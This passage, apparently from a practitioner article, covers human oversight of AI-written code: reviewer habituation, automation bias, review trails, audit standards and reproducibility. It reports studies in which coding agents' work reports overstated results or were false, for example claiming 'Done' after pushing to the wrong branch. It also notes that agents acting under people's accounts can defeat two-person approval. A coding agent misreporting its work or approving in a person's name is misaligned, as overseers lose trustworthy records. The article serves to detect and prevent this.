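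Some teams drop review without deciding to. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers showing that merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Osmani attributes this to reviewers not keeping pace and unread merges becoming normal. The increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% of merges to about 13%. Faros also sells products in this market.

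Reviewers also rely on the author to have taken care with the code, but the author may not have. When one interviewee asked an author about a choice in the code, the author replied, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another used to review less rigorously when a colleague usually wrote working code, but now has to treat every change like an intern's, because a colleague's good record is weak evidence about code they may not have read.

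Passing checks encourage the same assumption. An interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone views their mail, which the team realised only after the merge. In a supervised pipeline, the approver sees that both CI and the review agent have passed the change and may conclude that there is nothing left to find.

By the earlier estimate, a person who reads changes that a good review agent has already passed finds about one defect in every 140 changes. At ten changes a day, that is about one defect every three weeks. It is hard to keep reading carefully when you almost never find anything.

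*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this decay in open-source projects. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents during the first seven months of 2025, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Between the tenth of reviews done with the least experience and the tenth done with the most, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The size of the pull requests hardly changed. In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

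Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That argument is fairly weak, because reviewers also have less to say about better changes, and the agents' changes may have improved as vendors updated all four of the main agents during 2025. Without a measure of code quality, they can't rule out that reviewers were right to relax.

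### Signs of a gate that has stopped working

Most of the warning signs are cheap to collect, but each can make a careful reviewer look careless or the reverse.

| Sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Silent approvals | Nine in ten approvals have no comment | The review agent may have raised every point already, and a comment may come from an AI |
| Seconds per changed line | A 200-line change approved 40 seconds after the reviewer opened it | A page left open over lunch looks like careful reading, and reading in a separate editor doesn't register |
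| Approvals with no questions | The approver asked nothing before or after the merge | A clear description leaves little to ask |
| Long runs of approvals | Fifty in a row by one person | Careful reviewers also have long runs when defects are rare |

Comments have become a weaker sign that a person has read the change. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 23% of those asked about their use of AI for review had it post comments automatically, and 13% posted its comments by hand without changing them. A manager who tells people to leave more comments will probably get more unedited AI comments.

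Reading time is difficult to measure because code hosts mainly record when a pull request opens and when a review arrives. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the median time between the two rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 while comments fell. Pull requests were probably waiting longer in queues, so the increase isn't evidence of longer reading. Seconds per line is useful mainly for spotting extreme cases, such as 200 lines approved in 40 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to have read them.

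Yu and colleagues suggest auditing long runs of approvals. At a rate of one defect per 140 changes, even a careful reader has about a 70% chance of finding no defects in 50 changes. An audit triggered by 50 straight approvals would therefore flag many people who are doing the job well.

A better check is to have a second person review a random sample of approved changes without seeing the first reviewer's comments. Twenty changes a month at 15 minutes each take five hours. The team can then count the problems the approver should have caught and see whether they cluster in large changes or busy weeks.

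### Reviewing with an AI's findings in view

AI review is already routine at the company that Newman and colleagues studied. In their survey, 82% of respondents had personally used AI for review. Of those who rated its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster.

But Newman and colleagues tested four measures of AI use and exposure, and none was associated with less trouble keeping up with reviews. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more trouble, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The result therefore doesn't mean that the tools are useless, but it does suggest that adding a review agent won't clear the queue by itself.

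Of the 322 people asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. 56% spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Some interviewees made this shift because they trusted AI to catch the small errors, and others because they no longer had time to look for them. In the second group, small errors may now go unchecked.

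Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In code review, it could lead a person to confirm the agent's findings and look no further. Newman and colleagues asked developers how often they worried, after relying on AI, that they hadn't reviewed a change closely enough themselves, and 46% said at least half the time. This was the only major problem with AI review for which developers offered no helpful strategy.

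Direct experiments are scarce. Yang and colleagues summarise a controlled study by Tufano and colleagues, published in 2025, in which AI-generated reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The experts found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, saved no time, and felt no more confident. The reviews came from much weaker models than today's, so the result for severe issues could well be different now. The effect on attention seems more likely to last, because a more accurate list of problems gives people more reason to look only at the listed lines.

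In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, people caught about a third of the bugs that the best agent missed, but they reviewed the code without seeing that agent's findings. If they had looked only where the agent pointed, they would have caught few of those bugs. For high-risk changes, it therefore makes sense for the approver to read the diff before opening the agent's report. No experiment has tested this order, and the approver will sometimes spend time on a problem the agent has already found.

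Many reviewers won't like having to review a change before they see the AI's review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar with two versions of a review tool. One showed the AI's review at the start, and the other answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment did not measure how many defects they found.

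People can also be biased against AI. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes written by language models for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes and let them choose again. Some switched to the fix labeled as human-written, but most ignored the label.

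Apart from correctness, participants favoured fixes that kept the existing behaviour, looked easy to apply and came with a clear explanation of how they removed the vulnerability. A clear explanation helps a reviewer, but an author agent can explain a wrong change just as clearly.

### Practices at the gate

Newman and colleagues also asked which strategies had helped most. The table shows eight of the fourteen that don't depend on AI review.

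| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
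| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Training and sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether the strategies led reviewers to find more defects. People also chose only from strategies they had used or seen, which favors the common ones. Training looks better after allowing for this, because most of the few people who had come across it put it in their top two. However, some of them may have had only one or two strategies to choose from.

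Having the author review first also came top in a separate ranking of AI review strategies. In that strategy, which 69% had done or seen, the author runs an AI review and deals with its findings before asking a person to look. Some authors skip this step, and one engineering manager repeats the AI review after submission to catch them. In a supervised pipeline, the person who assigned the task has to take the author's place. Before asking the billing colleague to approve the refund change, the developer should read it and write two sentences on what it does and where it might be wrong.

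The advice to keep changes small long predates coding agents. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, describes a 2016 study of 911 developers at Microsoft in which the three main difficulties in review were large changes, slow feedback and understanding the reason for a change. Houck also reports that AI has increased the size of the median pull request by 64% in data from DX, a company that measures developer productivity. An agent can get around a limit on lines, so splitting changes by purpose works better. If the author agent renames 30 functions while fixing refunds, the renaming belongs in its own pull request, where the reviewer can skim it without missing the lines that calculate money.

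The results on descriptions and testing are mixed. In the table of problems above, 47% said that descriptions lacked context less often than before AI, and 20% said more often. But interviewees complained that generated descriptions left out why the author made a change, and that generated tests could pass without checking anything important. An agent can describe every edit in a diff but may not know the reason for the task, so the person who opened the issue should write the statement of intent before the agent starts. For proof of testing, the approver can rely on CI's record of a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new code.

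A team can also replace the plain approval button with one or two questions about the change. For the refund fix, the form could ask how much a customer gets back for each item when returning a ¥1,000 bundle of three. The answer is ¥333, ¥333 and ¥334, and a reviewer who worked it out from the code would notice if the code tried to refund ¥333.33. For the login change, the form could ask what a thief could do with a stolen laptop. Newman and colleagues cite Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who recommend making reviewers engage critically, but there is little evidence on whether such questions help in code review.

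The main weakness of asking approvers questions about a change is that they can paste the questions into an assistant. An answer that already appears in the agent's report also doesn't show that the approver understood the change. The questions become routine if they never vary, so it is better to save them for the few changes where a mistake would do serious harm.

Planted defects test human approval more directly. Someone puts a past bug back into an ordinary change and sends it through the normal review queue, on a branch that the server won't merge even if it's approved. Reviewers learn about the planted bug immediately after they decide. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Planting defects gives reviewers more to find and lets the team measure the share of defects that reviewers catch, which it can't do from approval records.

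The case for using planted defects in code review rests on this reasoning because trials of the practice are hard to find. The figures will be rough. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted defects, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. The team should agree to the exercise beforehand and keep it away from urgent repairs. It should report only the combined result, because people who fear a bad score will spend their time guessing which changes are fake. A larger organisation could also show the review agent's report on half of the planted changes and hide it on the rest, to measure how much the report influences its reviewers. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 40% would take about 100 changes in each group.

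None of this works unless reviewers have time for it. Houck reports that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, which is under three hours of a 40-hour week. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey already spent six to ten hours a week on it. Reserving more hours will therefore be unpopular unless managers count review as real work, which interviewees said managers often don't.

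Teams that reserve time for review also need to limit the queue. At 15 minutes a change, a reviewer with an hour a day reserved for review can read four changes properly, so five reviewers can read 20. If the agents open 40 changes a day, the team can let the other 20 wait, stop the agents from opening more, or merge some under a written rule. Otherwise, the reviewers will approve 40 changes in the time they need to read 20 properly.

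Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too many agent changes. This is hard for a billing team where only two people understand refunds. The team could add a third developer as a second reader until that person knows enough to take a turn. Reviews would be slower at first, but another person would learn how refunds work.

### Who still understands the code

A team that reads fewer changes may gradually stop understanding its own system. In their account of the Claude Code team's process, Wang and the other writers say code review has two jobs, finding problems and building shared understanding. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also reports them saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code, and adding that "we don't think anyone needs to".

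Few people ever understood every part of a large program, and teams managed because somebody understood each part. A model can also explain an unfamiliar file in a minute, even if the colleague who wrote it left years ago. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of the developers asked how they used AI for review said it helped them understand pull requests.

claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, accepts that many teams get by with partial understanding, but objects that this is a much weaker claim than saying nobody needs more. If Claude writes the code and also explains it, the team needs some way to notice when the explanation is confidently wrong. The commentary points to an example in Anthropic's own post, in which a model gave a neat answer about closing issues that was wrong in a way that mattered to users. One example says nothing about how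 often this happens. Still, the objection seems right for any part of the system where a wrong explanation could lead to an expensive decision.

Before Anthropic's post appeared, Artie Shevchenko made a broader argument in a talk covered by InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era*. Shevchenko argues that when people only skim changes, a team's shared understanding of its system erodes very quickly, which he calls "cognitive debt". Flaws in AI-written code are also harder to spot because the code looks plausible at first glance. Some developers at the company Newman and colleagues studied have a similar worry. One hesitated to let a review agent run unattended because review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

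In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) takes a position between the two. Osmani no longer advises people to review every line of generated code, but still wants some review of every change and a person who owns the decision to ship it. Osmani also co-wrote Anthropic's post, so this isn't an outside view of the company's process.

Researchers have measured very little that could settle the dispute. Newman and colleagues asked survey respondents whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, and 43% agreed while 38% disagreed, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When asked whether their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, 62% agreed and 19% disagreed. Both results measure people's opinions of review rather than their knowledge of the code, and people may not notice that their understanding has faded until something breaks.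 Only 8% of the respondents had never reviewed code before AI, so the survey also provides little evidence about whether newcomers are building the same knowledge.

To test whether developers still understand the code they approve, a team could ask one of them each quarter to explain, without an assistant, what happens when the payment provider stops responding halfway through a refund, and then compare the answer with the code. The team probably needs at least two people who can do this for refunds and two for login, though nobody needs to be able to do it for the whole shop. If an area has fewer than two, the team should send more of its changes to human reviewers, including harmless ones that the merge rule would let through, so that the reviewers learn the code.

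For complex changes, Shevchenko suggests that developers write a rough version by hand and then ask AI to improve it. They then review each proposed improvement separately, already understanding the solution. Shevchenko would also let code owners merge their own changes with only an AI's approval, after notifying the other owners, if the team is small and most of its members are owners. The case for this depends on the owner's knowledge of the code, so it is weaker in a supervised pipeline, where an agent wrote the change and the owner may never have worked through the problem.

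## Keeping a record of who checked what

Even if two people understand the refund code today, they may have left by the time a refund goes wrong. The team then depends on its review trail, the record of who or what checked each change, what they found and who approved it. The two workflows leave very different trails.

### What each workflow leaves behind

A human-driven workflow leaves a record of review comments, some discussion and a named person's approval. The reasons are often missing because the reviewer can ask the author directly. If the reviewer approves without comment, the record contains only a name and a time. The developer's session with the AI assistant usually stays on the developer's computer.

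A supervised pipeline can keep the task description, a log of the agent's session, the test output, the review agent's findings, the merge rule's decision and the approver's name. The session log for GitHub's agent includes the agent's reasoning, the tools it used, and the tests and linters it ran. Since March 2026, every commit by the agent has linked to its session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

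Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, judged how well a session log provides eleven kinds of information that reviewers want. The log directly records which agent, model and prompt produced the change. It contains partial information about most of the others, such as why the author chose this solution and whether the tests cover it, but none about whether the change needs a specialist. The researchers made these judgements themselves and haven't yet tested with reviewers whether the information helps.

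A full log is too long to read beside a diff, so Estes and colleagues propose a short extract in which every item cites a step in the log. It would show whether the agent saw the bug happen before editing, which search results it never opened, and whether it altered a test between runs. If the author agent's search for the rounding function returned the discount code but the agent never opened it, the billing colleague would know to check that code. Someone has to remove passwords and internal addresses before posting an extract.

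Anthropic's review system posts only the suspected bugs that pass its verification step. If a bug turns up later, the team can't tell from the pull request whether the agents missed it or the verification step rejected it. A team that builds its own reviewer should save the rejected findings too.

### Checks that ran and checks an agent described

Some of the trail comes from systems that recorded what happened, and some is only an agent's account of it.

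| Item in the trail | Evidence that | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CI result for a commit | Those tests ran on that version and passed | Whether they test the right thing |
| Command output in the session log | The command ran and gave this output | Whether it ran on the version that merged |
| The agent's reasoning and final report | The agent gave this explanation | Whether any of it is true |
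| A review finding | The review agent reported a problem at this line | Whether the problem is real |
| A completed review with no findings | The review finished | What the agent examined and discarded |
| The merge rule's decision | The rule gave this answer for these inputs | Whether the inputs, such as a model's risk rating, were right |
| A person's approval | Someone using that account approved this version | Whether anyone read it |

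Agents' accounts of their own work are often unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the session records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

Agents rarely invented the work itself. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, which agents admitted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only about 4% misreported whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to a different branch from the one the pull request used. In another, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy", based on a real health check of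 the previous version.

In both cases someone could have exposed the error by comparing two commit identifiers. A commit identifier is computed from the commit's contents and history, so it changes if anyone alters the commit. Every check in the record should therefore include the identifier of the version that was checked.

Software can do some of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the session's records. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Yang and colleagues also labelled the test data themselves, so the detector may do worse elsewhere. It still takes little effort to run before a person relies on the report.

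### How well agents describe their pull requests

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests with the code and found a serious mismatch in only 1.7% (*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*). Among 432 that they classified by hand as partly or wholly mismatched, the most common fault (45%) was a description of changes that weren't in the code.

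The 1.7% is far lower than the 37% for work reports, mainly because the test behind it is much cruder. That test checks whether the description's length fits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions match those that changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. The test could catch a claim about new tests when no test file changed, but not a false claim that refunds now add up. Even among the kinds of mismatch it looks for, it missed 45% of the clear cases in a hand-labelled sample.

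Teams merged 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the rest. Bad descriptions may not be the reason for this gap, because more than half of the mismatches came from GitHub Copilot, and teams merged only 3.4% of those. Many of these pull requests were probably unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

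Agents seem to describe code changes about as well as people do. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) scored how closely descriptions matched the changes. Agents' commit messages scored 0.72 and people's 0.68, while agents' pull request summaries scored 0.86 and people's 0.88.

In some ways agents leave a fuller record than people do. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) matched 1,454 agent-written pull requests with human-written ones from the same projects. Agents linked an issue in 30% of their pull requests, compared with 12% for people, and included tests in 33%, compared with 24% for people.

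A fuller record can also impress its readers. When a language model judged whether each pull request had evidence to match its changes, the agents led by 16 to 18 percentage points on three kinds of evidence. Under a fixed rule for unit tests, which ignores the description's wording, they led by only 6 points, and that lead was no longer statistically significant once Dautovi and Wu allowed for issue links and size. The rule measures a different kind of evidence, so the comparison isn't exact. The model's judgements also agreed poorly with those of two human raters, who hardly agreed with each other.

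These studies measure whether descriptions match the code or whether the expected evidence is present. There seems to be no good test of whether a more complete record helps a team find or repair faults sooner.

### Accounts, signatures and labels

The author's name on a commit is only text, so anyone can type a colleague's name or an agent's. A signed commit also carries a cryptographic signature that the code host can verify. GitHub's agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). The signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is right. GitHub lists the agent as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author. Anthropic's Claude can also open draft pull requests under its own GitHub identity.

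Separate accounts matter because a code host counts accounts, and an agent working under its operator's account looks exactly like that person. This can defeat a rule that two people must agree to a change:

| Who opens the pull request | Who approves it | What the host sees | People who made a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, under its own account | The developer who requested the work | An agent and a person | One |
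| Developer | Agent, under a colleague's account | Two people | One |
| Agent, under the developer's account | Agent, under a colleague's account | Two people | Possibly none |

GitHub prevents the first case for its own agent, as in the refund example. A team that runs its own bot may have to prevent it themselves, because the code host may have no record of who gave the bot its task. To prevent the other two cases, people shouldn't give an agent credentials that can approve changes in their name.

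A comment from a real person may not be a review either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues on agent-written pull requests, in which people often steered the agent rather than checking the code independently. For example, "Use the shared money library" is an instruction, and the person who wrote it may never have looked at the result.

Labels for AI-written code are less reliable than accounts because people add most of them voluntarily. Open-source projects commonly ask for a line such as "Assisted-By:" in the commit message, though *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found it unclear whether contributors comply. Some projects ask for more detail. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), the kornia project asks contributors to label each change human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, but doesn't punish anyone for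 mixing up the last two.

*The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found that most developers acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few credited them with writing code. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that 5% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human-written in a widely used dataset contained explicit signs of an agent. If a change has no agent label, its authorship is therefore unknown. A label on the whole pull request also doesn't identify who wrote each commit, since people may edit an agent's work.

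*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and reviewers of AI-written pull requests said they valued both a clear statement of ownership and information about the code's origin. For a team that already names an owner for every change, a label showing where the code came from is mostly useful for later analysis, such as comparing how often changes by agents and by people are reverted.

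### What standards and platforms record

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for showing where software came from and whether anyone tampered with it. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for source code:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve its history, and record who made each change, when, and which controls applied |
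| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own controls continuously, with evidence |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to protected branches |

The host must create the evidence for Level 2 at the time of the change, so a team can't write it up later for an audit. Level 4 approvals must cover the final version. SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human, so an agent doesn't count as an author or a reviewer. The refund change would therefore need two human reviewers if it came from the agent pipeline, but only one if a developer submitted it. SLSA allows exceptions for trusted robots, such as one that updates dependencies, if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows one developer's prompt probably doesn't meet that condition.

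Other standards cover different parts of the record. The payment card standard requires the reason for each change to a live system, its security impact, the approval, testing, and a way to recover from failure. The Secure Software Development Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that teams record and sort the problems that code review finds. None of the three specifically calls for the review agent's model version or prompt, so a team could pass an audit without knowing which model reviewed a change.

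Code hosts keep part of this record automatically. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each entry for an agent's action lists the action, a mark that the actor is an agent, the person who started it and the session, if there was one. Administrators can view 180 days of these entries. A trial feature for some large customers also exports the requests and responses, but truncates any over the size limit and marks them as incomplete. The payment card standard requires at least twelve months of audit logs for the systems it covers, so teams that run those systems may need to export their logs.

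The record should also include exceptions. GitHub, for example, lets administrators merge a pull request that nobody has approved.

### A record for the refund change

The record below uses invented identifiers and times. Software can fill in nearly all of it, and a team can store it as a file or as a comment on the pull request.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Issue 412: refunds on an order must add up to what the customer paid | Product manager |
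| Author | Claude Fable 5.2, under the agent's own account, at the developer's request, with a link to the session log | Code host |
| Reviewer | GPT-6 Astra, with the vendor's exact version identifier | Review software |
| Instructions | The prompt, AGENTS.md and the review rules, as of commit b20d | Repository |
| Change examined | First review: commit 4f1a. Second review: commit 9c3e | Review software |
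| Checks run | Build, types and all tests passed on 9c3e. The new $10.00 test failed on the old code | CI |
| Findings and their fate | No test for a currency without cents. The author agent corrected the rounding and added a ¥1,000 test in 9c3e. The second review finished with no findings | Review software and CI |
| Risk tier | High, because the change touches billing. One person other than the requester must approve | Merge rule, as of commit b20d |
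| Approver | The billing colleague, for commit 9c3e: "Read the issue, the report and the lines that calculate money" | Code host, and the colleague's own statement |
| Time | 2 December 2026: review finished 10:42, approval 14:20, merge 14:31 | Code host |
| Way to undo it | A switch that sends refunds in a chosen currency to staff | Developer |

The colleague's note takes ten seconds to write and is the only entry that describes what a person read. Like an agent's report, it is just a claim about what was done, but the colleague will have to answer for it.

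The merge rule and the review instructions change over time, so a record should include the version of each. Claude Ship's policy file and Kwon's review procedure are both under version control, so a record can point to the exact text in force at the time.

### Running a review again

The evidence indicates that an agent review can give different results when repeated, even if nothing about the review has changed. A team therefore can't rely on keeping only the code and repeating the review when someone asks about it. Monperrus disagrees, considering agent reviews deterministic and auditable and saying that a team can re-run them at any point.

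Dautovi and Wu had a model judge 19 pull requests three times each, using the same prompt. Only a third of the pull requests got the same complete verdict all three times, and a quarter of the individual judgements changed between runs. In a separate comparison, the fixed rule gave the same answer every time. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one may be more consistent.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on ten small web applications, running the same security review five times with each of five Claude configurations. Of the 158 distinct problems that a conventional scanner also reported, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that the scanner didn't report, only 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared just once. Based on their distribution across runs, one of these extra findings had about a 54% chance of appearing again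 in a second run. Snyk sells the scanner, which gave identical results each time.

A repeated finding can still be wrong. In one application, all 25 reviews reported a way to attack the database through a function that only wrote text to a log. In another, all 25 reported a similar weakness that was probably real, though the scanner had missed it.

Small changes to a reviewer's instructions can also change its risk estimate. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) kept the code and evidence fixed but added two lines to the prompt saying that a wrong approval was ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. This should affect how much risk the reviewer accepts, but not its estimate of the risk. But for three of the four reviewer models, the estimate changed by more than it varied between identical runs. A team can avoid this by asking the model only for the risk estimate and applying the threshold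 in ordinary code, and can then record both the estimate and the threshold.

Vendors also retire models, so after a year or two a team may be unable to repeat an agent's review exactly. A later run is a new review and can't establish what the first one found, so the first is auditable only if the team saved its original output. CI results are much easier to reproduce, provided the team has kept the same versions of its dependencies and tools.

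### From an incident back to its change

Suppose the shop starts selling in Kuwait in March 2027. The Kuwaiti dinar has 1,000 fils, so prices have three decimal places, but the refund change handles only currencies with two decimal places or none. A customer who returns one item from a 10-dinar bundle should get 3.333 dinars back. The code rounds this to 3.33, multiplies by 100 and sends 333 to the payment provider, which expects fils. The customer receives 0.333 dinars, about a tenth of the right amount, and complains.

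**Finding the change.** The developer on call finds that commit 9c3e last edited the line that converts the amount, and its pull request leads to the record. The tests covered dollars and yen, the review agent raised only yen, and the issue didn't mention which currencies the shop might add. Everyone who checked the change missed the same thing, so reminding the colleague to read more carefully would achieve little.

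**Limiting the damage.** The developer uses the switch listed in the record, called a feature flag, so that staff handle refunds in dinars until the code is repaired. Reverting the commit would bring back the missing cent and break refunds in yen. A feature flag turns off one behaviour without a new release, but only if someone built it in beforehand. Neither a flag nor a revert repays customers who were underpaid, and the period to search for them runs from the release to the time the flag was used.

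The developer writes a test with the expected refunds of 3.333, 3.333 and 3.334 dinars, and confirms that it fails on 9c3e and passes on the repair. A broader CI check then runs every money calculation in currencies with zero, two and three decimal places. The team also adds the bug to the known defects it uses to test its review agent.

The same records let the team search for similar faults. It can list every merge that changed money-handling code without a test in a three-decimal currency, or every billing change that the same model version reviewed. If the team had kept only approvals, someone would have to reopen each pull request to find these changes.
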